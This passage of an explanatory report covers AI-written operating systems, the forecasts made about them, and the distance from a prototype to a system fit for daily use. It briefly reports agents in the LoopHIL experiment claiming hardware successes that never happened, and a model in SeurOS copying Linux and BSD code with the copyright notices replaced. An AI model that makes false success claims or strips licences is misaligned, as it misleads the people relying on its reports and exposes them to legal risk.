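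In the table below, "met" means that the build satisfies the clause if the published account is accurate. Google's build has no "not met", mainly because Google published so little about what the finished system can do. Google would probably have shown a desktop if the system had one, so the "unknown" for a graphical interface probably means no. Anthropic's "unknown" for memory management is harder to interpret. Systems with windows usually have memory management, but VibeOS has a desktop and still lets any program overwrite the kernel.

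| Clause | Google's build | Anthropic's build |
|---|---|---|
| Finished in under a day | Met: 12 hours, according to second-hand company figures | Not met: eight days |
| No human feedback, oversight or assistance | Unknown: no guidance or corrections, but Google doesn't mention restarts or approvals | Unknown: reports differ between no help and limited help |
| Graphical interface | Unknown: Google mentions no desktop | Met: windows and a start menu |
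| Application scheduling | Met: process management | Unknown: no details of the scheduler |
| Memory management | Met | Unknown: no details |
| Control of input and storage devices | Unknown: a keyboard driver and a file system, but no mention of a disk driver | Met: drivers for keyboard and disk |
| Runs directly on a physical machine | Unknown: Google names no machine | Met: a laptop |
| AI wrote all the software, without importing or adapting operating system code | Unknown: no code or logs | Unknown: no code |
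| Can install Doom | Unknown: Google's staff played it, but it may have been built in | Unknown: no mention of Doom |
| Runs Doom for two hours without crashing | Unknown | Unknown |
| Public proof | Unknown: a short video of the build in progress | Unknown: a video of the finished system |

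## How did forecasters arrive at their dates, and how have the dates held up?

Seven months before Google announced its build, traders on Manifold expected an AI-written operating system in about 2033. The trend in METR's time horizons suggested a date between late 2027 and early 2031. Both forecasts look late compared with the builds of 2026, but forecasters can mean different things by a date, and most were predicting something other than an operating system.

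### What did Manifold's 2033 mean?

Manifold labelled the year "expected", meaning it was an average. On a question about a date, traders use play money to buy shares in ranges of years. A share pays one unit if the event falls in its range and nothing otherwise. If shares in 2026–2028 cost 0.35, a trader who thinks the chance is higher than 35% can expect to profit from buying them, and each purchase raises the price. Once nobody expects to profit from further trading, the prices can serve as the crowd's probabilities. Multiplying the middle year of each range by its probability and adding the results gives the average.

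The numbers below are invented, but they give the same average that Manifold showed:

| Middle of the range | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 35% | 35% |
| 2030 | 25% | 60% |
| 2035 | 20% | 80% |
| 2044 | 20% | 100% |

The most likely year is 2027. The median, the year by which the running total passes 50%, is 2030. The average is later, at 2033, because of the 20% in the last row. If that 20% were at 2060, the average would be 2036 and the median would stay the same. *When will an AI be able to write an OS from scratch* counts "never" and every year after 2044 as 2044, which limits this effect but doesn't remove it. A trader could therefore have agreed with the 2033 average and still have thought the milestone more likely than not by 2030.

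Manifold has also run simpler date markets, where a single price represents a year between the earliest and latest possible. These markets give an average but no distribution. In October 2025, the page showed only the expected year, so the traders' median is unknown.

Very few people set this price. The figures at the top of the page, 16 and 692, are apparently the number of traders and the play money they had bet. Small bets can move such a thinly traded market a long way. In a common design, an automated dealer starts with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" shares and keeps their product constant. If the dealer starts with 100 of each, a bet of 50 moves the price from 50% to 69%. If it starts with 1,000 of each, the same bet moves the price to 52%. On a single-price question that covers 20 years, the bet would shift the date by almost four years in the first case and six months in the second.

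Traders also have little reason to correct a mistake, because a bet against an early date may not pay out until 2044. No price from after May 2026 is known, nor is any ruling by MaxHarms on the two builds. The 2033 date is best read as the rough opinion of a handful of people before either company had announced anything.

### Forecasts about smaller programs

LordNPython (2023) asked on Metaculus, another forecasting site, *When will a free and public AI be able to write working programs*. The question covered programs of at least 50,000 lines and didn't mention operating systems, but it is the one behind a claim, circulating online since about 2023, that Metaculus expected AI to write an operating system by 2029. Metaculus members enter probabilities directly instead of betting, and the site combines them and reports a median. The 38 forecasters' median was July 2026 when Metaculus annulled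 the question in June 2024. That date looks good in hindsight, because Carlini's agents wrote their C compiler of about 100,000 lines in early 2026, although the model they used wasn't free.

Markets on whether AI can write 10,000-line programs, roughly the size of xv6, are busier. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to write bug-free code of that length reliably from a plain-language description. The Manifold question *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* is based on his prediction. Its creator added "reasonably" because they consider "bug-free" silly and impossible to test. The question had apparently attracted 112 traders and 36 times as much play money as the operating system question, and the traders gave AI an 80% chance of succeeding. On Metaculus, 237 forecasters gave a similar question 95%.

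Passing Marcus's test wouldn't produce a usable operating system. Ten thousand lines are enough for a small kernel but not for a desktop, and the program wouldn't have to interact directly with hardware. In another way, Marcus's test is stricter than MaxHarms's, which requires only one success and allows some bugs.

As recently as September 2024, traders were much less confident about shorter programs. *One Year from now, will GPT-5 (or another AI model)* (2023), a Manifold question about a sophisticated 2,000-line program with several user interfaces, a database and concurrent threads, stood at 25% with two months left. Some traders may have doubted the judge's decision more than the models' ability, but the low probability fits the general skepticism that year.

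Forecasters missed by more on an older Metaculus question, *When will programs write programs for us?* (2016). The median of the 170 forecasters was November 2026, and the middle half of their probability ran from March 2023 to July 2032. The question resolved in July 2021, before that range began. The reason was probably OpenAI's paper on Codex, an early code-writing model, which came out on the resolution date Metaculus gives.

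### What did AI researchers expect?

The largest source of expert dates is a series of surveys by the research project AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The survey asked when each of 39 tasks would become feasible, including building an entire payment-processing website from scratch without human help. The combined answers put the chance of that being feasible by 2028 at 50% or more.

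For each task, about 250 researchers each gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. If three researchers give chances of 90%, 50% and 10% by 2028, the combined chance is 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement, so a different analyst could get different dates from the same answers.

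The wording of the question changes the answers even more. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the chance of reaching it within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group's answers implied that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people in 17 years, while the second group's implied 34. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

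AI Impacts has since published a fourth round, described on its website in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, researchers now expect machines to be able to do every task by 2042, compared with 2047 a year earlier and 2061 in 2016. But they don't expect every occupation to be automated until 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two milestones should arrive at about the same time. The 56-year gap suggests that neither date deserves much weight.

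AI Impacts collected the answers for the fourth round in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. Only 10% of the people invited replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies, who are best placed to know about unreleased models, are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less, which made their researchers less likely to be invited.

The payment website is a more useful comparison because it is a specific piece of software, but it is far easier to build than an operating system, since it runs on top of one and can use well-documented libraries. The survey's definition of "feasible" is also loose. A task counts if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get an AI to do it in less than a year of trying, with any number of failed attempts and rewritten prompts, whereas MaxHarms allows the AI a day. By the survey's definition, an operating system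 became feasible up to a year before a company first demonstrated one.

By 2026, agents had written a compiler and a browser, so they could probably also build a payment website that met the survey's standard. That would make the researchers' forecast for this task about two years too late. Some forecasts from the 2016 round were too late, and others were too early. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, researchers expected AI to write code for standard algorithms such as quicksort in 2026, but it did so in 2021. They also expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by mid-2021 and to beat the best players of Angry Birds by 2020, and neither had happened when the article was written.

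### When will AI take over AI development?

Several well-known forecasts are about the automation of AI companies' own work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, predicts the arrival of an "automated coder". It defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

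The group first judges how long a time horizon such an AI would need on METR's scale. It then estimates how much effective compute (computing power, adjusted for improvements in algorithms) a model needs to reach that horizon, and projects when a company will have that much. The result depends on the same METR measurements as the extrapolation to 2,000 hours of human work, so agreement between the two wouldn't independently confirm either one.

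The AI Futures Project's dates seem to have moved both earlier and later. In April 2025, the group named 2027 as the most likely year for fully autonomous coding. In December, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the new model assumed less help from AI before that point. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported a move from 2027 to the early 2030s.

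That comparison exaggerates the change. Major newspapers compared the old most likely year with the new median, according to a summary of AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In the invented distribution above, the most likely year is 2027 and the median is 2030, so the same comparison would suggest a three-year shift even though no forecast had changed. Kokotajlo said the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published AI 2027 and were now "a bit longer still".

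By the middle of 2026, forecasters had moved their dates slightly earlier again. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites an AI Futures update from November subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, is a more advanced milestone than an automated coder.

Neither milestone implies a date for an operating system. An automated coder has to be more valuable than a whole engineering staff, which spends much of its time changing enormous existing programs. An AI, like a student, could write one operating system without being able to do that. Conversely, a company might find AI indispensable for coding while its engineers still plan each project and correct the agents every few hours.

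In his May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives at least a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He bases this on the results of many benchmarks rather than a formal model. For example, on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce a scientific paper's results using its code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On a test of improving small language models, agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for human researchers.

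Some of this evidence is weaker than the essay suggests. Clark calls SWE-bench a reliable proxy for coding skill and cites a score of 93.9%. But if OpenAI's audit is right, an agent that solved every sound problem in SWE-bench Verified and no flawed ones would score about 84%. The essay also cites Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, who thinks a time horizon of about 100 hours by the end of 2026 isn't unreasonable. Her estimate has held up better. A horizon of 40 hours in September would reach about 85 hours by the end of December if it doubled every 3.6 months.

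Clark believes AI can already write almost any program and perhaps do all the engineering in AI development, but he is unsure whether it can come up with the ideas. By his account, AI has largely solved the kind of work that writing an operating system requires. Someone who accepts his argument should therefore expect an operating system before 2028, rather than treat his 2028 date as a forecast for one.

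Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is the closest to a forecast of this task, because the company's definition includes writing "difficult codebases from scratch". The definition also requires the AI to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, so powerful AI can't arrive before AI can write difficult codebases, but it could arrive long after. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that the prediction is unlikely to come true. The operating system build doesn't settle that argument, because it is evidence about only one part of a long definition.

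The Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel of experts, known as LEAP, about AI progress up to 2030 and beyond. It asked them what share of the panel would later say that a "rapid" scenario best matched what had happened. The institute reported the result, 23%, in wording that readers could take to mean the chance of the scenario happening. But an expert who thinks rapid progress impossible, and expects about a quarter of the panel to be easily impressed and choose it, would also answer about 23%. A commenter in the forum discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that the institute corrected the wording after criticism. Under either reading, the figure is a poor guide to operating systems, because a rapid scenario covers far more than software.

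### The sceptics of 2024

The most direct published opinion in 2024 was that AI was far from able to write an operating system. In Analytics India Magazine's *If Only AI of Today Could Write Windows…*, Greg Diamos, co-founder of the AI company Lamini, asked whether the AI of the day could write Windows. He recalled a language model from 2017 that could write two beginner's exercises. By 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 could write a calculator app, but Windows was "probably out of reach".

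Analytics India Magazine gave several reasons:

- Language models were weak at reasoning and mathematics.
- They couldn't build something from scratch unless they had already seen code for something similar.
- An operating system combines memory management, file systems, drivers, security and networking, in several programming languages.
- The work requires specialised knowledge of hardware and the coordination of many people.

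This was an accurate description of 2024. Şenol's attempt with what he thinks was Claude Sonnet 3.6, a model from that autumn, failed to put even the word "hello" on the screen. Some of the reasons have since weakened, because models have become much better at reasoning and agents can now coordinate with one another to some extent. The second reason may still be true, but it was never much of an obstacle to building an operating system, because models were trained on the code of dozens of them.

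The sceptics were also talking about Windows, which has millions of lines of code and supports almost any PC. *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* describes how a model wrote a small kernel in the style of Windows NT less than two years after that article. Nobody has shown that an AI can write Windows itself, so Diamos's example still holds, but the broader view that AI could not build an operating system of any kind lasted about two years. Analytics India Magazine hedged even at the time, ending by suggesting that OpenAI's coming reasoning models might mean "we are almost there".

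### How do the forecasts compare with 2026?

| Forecast | When made | Date | What had happened by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: programs that write programs | From 2016 | November 2026 | Resolved in July 2021 |
| Grace and colleagues: payment website | 2023 | 50% by 2028 | Probably feasible |
| LordNPython: programs of 50,000 lines | 2023–24 | July 2026 | A compiler of about 100,000 lines, but not from a free AI |
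| *When will an AI be able to write an OS from scratch* | October 2025 | 2033 (average) | Two builds reported, neither clearly qualifying |
| AI Futures Project: automated coder | December 2025 | Early 2030s | No company is known to have reached it |
| Clark: AI builds its successor alone | May 2026 | 60% or more by the end of 2028 | Still open |

Forecasts about writing code have more often been too late than too early, though this list is too short to establish a rule. People who follow the field closely have also predicted progress too late in shorter-range forecasts. In January 2026 the blog Planned Obsolescence published ten predictions for the year and a forecast of METR's time horizon. By March the time horizon forecast was clearly too low. The blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores the ten predictions in August and concludes that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than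 predicted.

The misses varied. AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, well beyond the prediction that they would solve its hardest problem, but they were far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. An operating system that has to run Doom is easier to specify than a wedding. The author had picked many of the tasks because they were easy to specify, and Planned Obsolescence acknowledges that such tasks are also easier for AI.

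### Why did the builds come so early?

We can use METR's trend to measure how surprising Anthropic's build was. GPT-6 Astra's horizon in autumn 2026 implies that the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 40 hours. A desktop prototype represents at least 2,000 hours of human work, about 50 times as long. A good explanation of Anthropic's result should account for much of that 50-fold gap.

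Using many agents in parallel explains part of the gap. If the largest indivisible piece of the work would take a person 300 hours, dividing the work reduces the gap from a factor of 50 to about 7. But single agents have also beaten the trend. A bootable kernel would take a person at least 500 hours, more than ten times Astra's horizon, yet Fable 5 wrote Suiche's kernel in one session. Smadi's ASOS has a desktop, and no large team of agents worked on it. Parallel agents mainly save time, which matters for a question with a one-day limit.

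Large budgets explain even less of the surprise for most of these forecasts. The AI Impacts survey told researchers to imagine one of the best-resourced laboratories, and MaxHarms sets no limit on spending, so both sets of forecasters could have allowed for an expensive attempt. METR's measurements are an exception because METR limits how much text each run can generate. Writing the code didn't require a large budget, though. ASOS cost about $88 on top of a subscription and took eight days of an experienced engineer's attention. Google spent about ten times as much on a system with fewer features. Part of the extra money went on agents that planned, reviewed and audited, which Smadi had done in person for ASOS, so a large budget may be more useful for replacing the supervisor than for getting more code.

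The abundance of published examples seems more important. Models were trained on the code of many kernels, and this isn't reflected in a time horizon averaged over varied tasks or in a survey about payment websites. Rabanser and colleagues raised the same point about Google's build. If they are right, agents should do worse on equally long projects for which no public code exists. METR's finding that models designed no useful AI evaluations hints at this, but evaluations are also much harder to check than kernels, so either difference could be the cause.

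Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that an agent can build a great deal of software through small changes, as long as it can check whether each one worked. It also considers whether METR's tests understate what models can do because the scaffold doesn't push them to write tests and then work until the tests pass. If agents depend on small, checkable changes, drivers and system calls should be easy for them, while the scheduler and locks should be hard because concurrent software is difficult to build in small steps. Suiche's project doesn't fit this prediction well, since Fable 5 finished the scheduler quickly and Opus 4.8 then spent eight days on compatibility with Microsoft's programs. But nobody has yet searched that scheduler systematically for timing errors, and published examples fit the prediction better.

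An experiment that no one is known to have tried could separate the two explanations. Researchers could invent a processor with its own instructions and devices, supply an emulator and a manual, and ask AI agents to write an operating system for it. The result would be as easy to check as before, but the agents would have no existing drivers or startup code to remember. They would still know the general principles of scheduling and memory management, as a human expert would.

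Finally, the companies may have used looser definitions of success than the forecasters, which could explain a large part of the gap. On METR's curve, with Claude Opus 4.5's slope, an agent has about a 9% chance of completing a task 50 times as long as its horizon, and a company needs only one success to make an announcement. The curve is untested at that length, so the 9% is only a rough guide, and neither company has said how many times it tried.

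The finished systems may also represent less work than the human projects used for comparison. Google's has no floating-point support and no known desktop. Anthropic's has many features, but nobody outside the company has tested them, and a feature that works in a short video may take a small fraction of the work needed for one that works every day. If the prototype represents 500 hours of human work instead of 2,000, the gap falls from a factor of 50 to about 12. Published examples and loose definitions could plausibly explain most of the surprise, and parallel agents the rest.

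### Is there a gap at all?

Someone who bet on a late date could reply that the forecast hasn't been disproved, because MaxHarms set strict conditions and neither build clearly meets them. A partial success in 2026 doesn't make a 2033 forecast for the full milestone wrong.

This reply is correct about the question as written. MaxHarms put a time limit in the title, and a judge who counted Anthropic's build because it was impressive would be ignoring that limit. Forecasting sites depend on this kind of strictness. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* calls resolution criteria the "small print" and gives the example of a bet on whether Iran's supreme leader will lose power, which he could do by being "prevented from fulfilling his duties." Read literally, that might include being stuck in a lift for half an hour during an important meeting. Thousands of markets close each month, so some are bound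 to depend on cases like this.

The reply is less convincing as a defence of the reasoning behind 2033. In October 2025, few people who expected the milestone that late would have predicted that a company would report an unattended eight-day build of a desktop system 13 months later. They would have expected several years in which agents could build kernels but not desktops, or could build desktops only with human help. If Anthropic's account is accurate, agents passed through those stages within months of each other in 2026. A trader who learned this and still kept the date at 2033 must believe that shortening the build to a day, or passing the Doom test, will take longer than all the progress from Llama 3.1's calculator to a working desktop.

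## How far is a prototype from a system people could use every day?

A system could satisfy every clause of the Manifold question and still be useless to almost everybody. It would have to work on only one computer, it could be buggy and insecure, and it wouldn't need a web browser. The fourth level, the daily-use system, has no agreed criteria. The measures in this table are one reasonable way to separate it from a desktop prototype:

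| Item | Desktop prototype | Daily-use system |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Runs on one physical computer | Wi-Fi, graphics and sleep mode work on nine out of ten common laptops, including models the builders never tested |
| Applications | Runs its own programs and perhaps Doom | Runs a current browser and most of the programs its users already depend on |
| Reliability | Runs for a few hours without crashing | Loses data less than once in ten years of use |
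| Security | No requirement | Survives months of testing by outsiders who try to break in |
| Maintenance | No requirement | Users get repairs for serious faults within about a week, for years |

### Hardware

Drivers make up most of the code in a mature kernel. *Linux Kernel 7.1-rc2*, an analysis of Linux's source code on a personal website, lists about 17.9 million lines of C in the drivers folder, which is 73% of the C code it lists, excluding header files. Including sound drivers, which have a separate folder, would raise the share to about 79%. The kernel's core, scheduler and memory management together account for only 3%.

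A new system would take less work than these numbers suggest, because any one computer uses only a few of the drivers. An agent writing for a single laptop might need a dozen. Some of the code is also repetitive. *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, by sk, puts AMD's graphics driver at about 6.35 million lines, but these include long, mostly machine-generated lists of hardware registers. Three kinds of hardware would still cause an agent particular trouble.

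A Wi-Fi chip runs its own firmware, which the driver often has to load each time the computer starts. The driver and the firmware exchange messages in a format the manufacturer may never have published. The driver also has to follow each country's rules on radio channels and transmission power.

Basic graphics are easy, because a PC's firmware can give the kernel a ready-made framebuffer. But without a driver for the graphics chip, the main processor has to draw everything, videos may stutter, the battery drains faster and a second monitor may stay blank. That driver is much harder to write, since a modern graphics chip is practically a separate computer that needs its own compiler and memory manager.

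When a laptop goes to sleep, every driver has to save its device's settings before the power goes off and restore them afterwards. If one driver does this incorrectly, the laptop may wake with a black screen. The firmware supplies some of the instructions for sleep, and manufacturers may have tested them only with Windows. An ordinary emulator can't reproduce the resulting quirks or show how much battery sleep mode uses.

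Most hobbyists haven't tackled these problems. In *The Framebuffer People*, Seuros describes spending two months downloading every operating system posted on r/osdev, a Reddit forum for operating system developers. Almost none started on real hardware, and none had software for Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Seuros, who contributes to the operating system FreeBSD, complains that nobody writes drivers "because everyone lives in a framebuffer", relying on emulators that already handle the hard parts. The post is more a rant than a survey and doesn't list the projects, but it is consistent with VibeOS, whose developer never got Wi-Fi to work.

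The post praises one system, MOROS, whose developer spent five years on it, bought old computers and extra cards to test the drivers, and got it running on several generations of ThinkPad laptops. Anthropic's prototype may lack Wi-Fi support, like the others. CNews quotes the company as saying that the prototype has a network driver, but the quotation doesn't mention Wi-Fi, so the driver could be for a wired connection.

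An October 2026 experiment with radio hardware suggests that agents would do better with test machines, provided they also had measuring instruments. *LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four tasks. In the hardest, the agent had to program a small tag that sends data by reflecting another device's radio signal, and get an ordinary commercial receiver to accept the data. If the tag's timer is off by half a percent, the receiver rejects everything the tag sends, and the tag reports no error.

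With only the hardware attached, the models completed 13 of 24 runs. With a scaffold that added instruments, expert notes and independent checks, they completed 19, and the number of models that succeeded on the hardest task rose from one to five of the six. The agents could use the hardware in both setups, so access alone wasn't enough. In seven of the runs without the scaffold, all by the two least capable models, the agent claimed a success that the hardware didn't confirm. Each model tried each task only once per setup. A Wi-Fi driver is also far more complicated than these radio links.

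A single test machine can also mislead an agent. In *SeurOS*, Seuros describes how language models wrote an operating system over four months in 2022 and 2023 for $8,000. It ran on a Lenovo X200 laptop but froze on a second computer. The drivers were full of fixed addresses and timings that worked only on the X200, because the model had kept whatever made that laptop start. Today's models are much better, but an agent that tests on one machine still can't tell which of its assumptions hold only on that machine.

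More machines would help, and old ones are cheap. Seuros's *How to Build an OS Without Being a Degenerate* puts the price of a used ThinkPad at $40, so a thousand would cost about $40,000, probably much less than Anthropic spent on its build. But testing on old ThinkPads wouldn't show whether a system works on this year's laptops. Each machine would also need equipment to press its power button, close its lid and record its screen.

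More capable models could do most of the programming, and might even work out how an undocumented device operates by watching its Windows driver, but they would still need the device. They would sometimes also need the manufacturer's cooperation, because some chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has digitally signed, and distributing that firmware with the new system requires permission.

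Cloud servers avoid most of this difficulty. They usually run operating systems inside virtual machines, which offer a short list of standard devices whatever the real hardware is. An AI-written system could therefore be in daily use on servers well before it works on most laptops.

### Applications

A browser is the most important program for most people, since they use it for email, documents and banking. Developers usually get one by porting, which means adapting an existing program's source code to the new system. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, has tens of millions of lines of code, but only a small part deals directly with the operating system. A developer first has to provide the standard functions that the browser expects for files, memory, threads and network connections, and then connect the browser to the new system's windows, fonts, keyboard and sound.

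A browser needs three features that Doom doesn't, and Google listed all of them as missing from its system. The operating system has to support floating-point arithmetic, which browsers use constantly. The kernel has to let programs run machine code that they generate while running, as a browser's JavaScript engine does. It also has to enforce the sandboxes that confine web pages. The work continues after the first working version, because browser makers release updates every few weeks, often to fix security holes.

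The alternative is to imitate an existing system so closely that its programs run without changes. Linux is easier to imitate because its source code is public, but it has more than 300 system calls, compared with 34 in Smadi's ASOS. Kurtzer's Ginux could run some unmodified Linux programs after eleven days, but supporting the rest can take much longer. Microsoft built a Linux compatibility layer for Windows in 2016, and three years later it introduced a version that ran a real Linux kernel instead, partly because too many programs didn't work on the original.

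Imitating Windows is harder because Windows programs rely on thousands of functions in Microsoft's libraries, including behaviour that Microsoft never documented. Volunteers have worked on ReactOS, an imitation of Windows, since 1998, and it still isn't a full replacement. Suiche's kernel ran three small Microsoft tools after eight days of work.

Even so, compatibility work suits agents well. *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* describes a debugger inside the kernel that records each program's requests and the responses. An agent can run a program, find the first request that fails, add the missing function and try again, checking its results against the original system throughout. Better models and larger budgets would probably help compatibility more than any other item in the table. A few programs, though, also depend on approval from other companies. A streaming service may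 refuse to send high-quality video to a system whose copy protection it hasn't approved, and some online games won't run on a system that their anti-cheating software doesn't recognise.

MaxHarms requires the AI to write all of the system's software, so supplying a ported browser with the system would probably break the rule. A browser that the user installs later should be as acceptable as Doom. For a daily-use system, it makes more sense to require only that the kernel, drivers and desktop be written from scratch, just as Windows is still Microsoft's work when its users install Chrome. The agents should also be allowed to imitate Linux's system calls, as long as they write their own code to implement them.

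Borrowing drivers is a sensible way to support more hardware, but a system that relied on them would not be built from scratch. Haiku gets much of its network support by running FreeBSD drivers through a compatibility layer, and Seuros recommends adapting manufacturers' open-source drivers and crediting the manufacturers.

Borrowing can also happen without anyone intending it. Seuros finally read the SeurOS code and recognised parts of it from Linux and the BSD family of systems. The model had replaced the original copyright notices with Seuros's name. Seuros, a hobbyist, gave up the project, but a company with thousands of users would have to replace the copied code or follow its licences. Linux's licence would require the company to publish the source code of anything built on that code.

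### Security and correctness

Tests that an agent writes for its own kernel can show very little. One of the 14 tests that Suiche's kernel passed sends data to a dummy device and checks that the device accepted every byte. The device discards whatever it receives, so the test would pass even if the kernel had corrupted the data on the way. Suiche lists fuzzing and formal methods among the checks the kernel hadn't yet gone through.

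A fuzzer is a program that feeds software large amounts of random or slightly altered input and checks for failures. To test a kernel, it makes long sequences of system calls, then keeps and varies the ones that reach new code. This can expose bugs that ordinary programs never trigger. Xv6's program loader, for example, adds two 32-bit numbers from a file, and a total that is too large wraps round to a small one. A fuzzer that picks the two numbers at random would cause this in half of its attempts.

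Google's kernel fuzzer, syzkaller, has found thousands of faults in Linux, in code that experienced programmers had already reviewed. Agents can run such a tool without supervision, and it can find faults that they miss because they misunderstand the code. But a fuzzer detects only visible symptoms, such as a crash, a freeze or a memory error, so it would miss a fault that lets one user read another's files.

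A formal proof can rule out that kind of fault too. The developers of seL4, for example, described the kernel's intended behaviour in a mathematical language, wrote a more detailed version, and proved that both this version and the C code do only what the original description allows. A program called Isabelle checks every step of the proof. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), the proof excludes crashes and undefined behaviour (operations whose result the C language doesn't specify). Later proofs cover which programs may access which data and how information can flow between them.

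Such proofs take a lot of work. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of seL4 as 8,700 lines of C and about 600 lines of assembly, supported by roughly 200,000 lines of proof. The original proof took about 20 person-years, or more than four and a half hours for each line of C. At the same rate, a proof for ASOS would take 59 person-years, and one for all of Linux's drivers would take about 41,000. The seL4 proof also doesn't cover file systems or most drivers, which the developers left to ordinary programs outside the kernel to keep it small.

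AI could greatly reduce this effort, partly because Isabelle rejects any proof that contains a mistake, so nobody has to trust the model. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on about 200,000 steps from seL4's existing proofs, each with an explanation. They tested it on 660 of the project's theorems, and it proved 52% of them. The best earlier result was 27%, by GPT-4 on a different set of 340 theorems.

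The test was easier than proving a new kernel correct. People had already stated the theorems, and the model was given the relevant definitions and helper results, which are often the hardest part to find. The researchers kept the test theorems out of their own training data, but seL4's proofs are public, so the base model may have been trained on them. The half of the theorems that the model couldn't prove is also likely to include those with the longest and hardest proofs.

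Larger systems can probably do much more. Punto Informatico reports Anthropic's claim that 1,000 agents took about 30 hours to turn the famously difficult proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. If agents can do that, proving a kernel of seL4's size correct may soon take days instead of decades. But Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, whereas a full description of what a kernel should do takes thousands, and Isabelle can't check whether that description matches what users need. Better models would remove most of the labour of proving, but somebody would still have to decide what "secure" means for files, passwords and network connections.

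### Maintenance

An operating system that people rely on needs continual work. More than 2,000 developers contributed to Linux 7.1, and sk found that the source code had grown by about 563,000 lines by the first test version of 7.2. Old hardware can also need support for decades. Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026) reports that developers have only now removed the Linux driver for a speech synthesiser card from 1991.

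If no person has read the code, another agent is the obvious choice to repair it. This works well for small systems. At ten tokens a line, ASOS is about 260,000 tokens, which fits in the largest context windows, so a new agent could read all of it before changing anything. A system of a million lines would be about ten million tokens, so an agent would have to choose which parts to read. If it missed a rule about locks in a file it hadn't opened, its repair could cause a new fault.

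The evidence on larger programs is mixed. When Carlini's C compiler reached 100,000 lines, his agents' fixes kept breaking other features. Bun is about ten times as large and stays in daily use, but it began as a translation of a program that people had designed, and people who know that design still maintain it. Suiche's kernel is more encouraging, because Claude Opus 4.8 spent eight days extending and repairing code that Fable 5 had written. Fable 5 had explained its reasons in comments, including one saying that a step was missing because the kernel couldn't run ordinary programs yet, and that it would have to be added in the system call code. But the kernel was still small enough for a model to read in full.

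None of these projects shows whether agents can maintain a large operating system of their own design for several years. The first unattended build of a desktop is too recent for anyone to know. Better models will probably help a lot, since larger context windows and fewer mistakes would make repairs safer.

Other parts of maintenance depend on people. A fault may occur only on one user's laptop with one printer, so the agent needs a good report from that user and perhaps access to the printer. *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* also lists ownership and liability as unsolved problems, and says that people must be able to repair the code themselves. A hospital whose computers have stopped working needs a company that will answer the phone and accept responsibility, even if an agent writes the fix.

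### What does this imply for the date?

Agents could do most of the programming for an everyday system soon after a team of them can reliably build a desktop prototype. If Anthropic's account is accurate, a company with similar resources could probably produce a system for a few chosen laptops, with a ported browser and good Linux compatibility, by about 2028. Enthusiasts could use it every day, but it would not yet meet the hardware measure in the table, which includes laptops the builders never tested.

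Better AI models would speed up the programming more than the remaining work. Reliability takes time to demonstrate, although a large group of testers can shorten the wait. To be 95% confident that a system loses data less than once in ten years of use, testers need about 30 years of combined use without a loss, which is equivalent to 360 laptops used for a month. A loss in the third week would mean finding the fault, fixing it and restarting the test. Hardware support takes longer, because manufacturers release new devices every year and some don't publish the information needed to write drivers.

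The larger uncertainty is whether anyone will pay to turn a prototype into a system for daily use. A prototype can bring a company attention when it launches a model, but supporting users' laptops for years would bring in very little money while Linux is free and already works on most of them. Seuros mentions that GhostBSD, a complete desktop system that people use every day, receives only about 1,000 Canadian dollars a month in donations. An AI company might still fund the work to show what its models can do, or a government might fund it to get a system without foreign code.

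With a committed sponsor, a daily-use system written from scratch could plausibly arrive between 2029 and 2032. Allowing borrowed drivers would bring that forward by a year or more, because hardware support is the slowest part. Without a sponsor, the fourth level might not be reached for many years, even if agents become fully capable of writing such a system.
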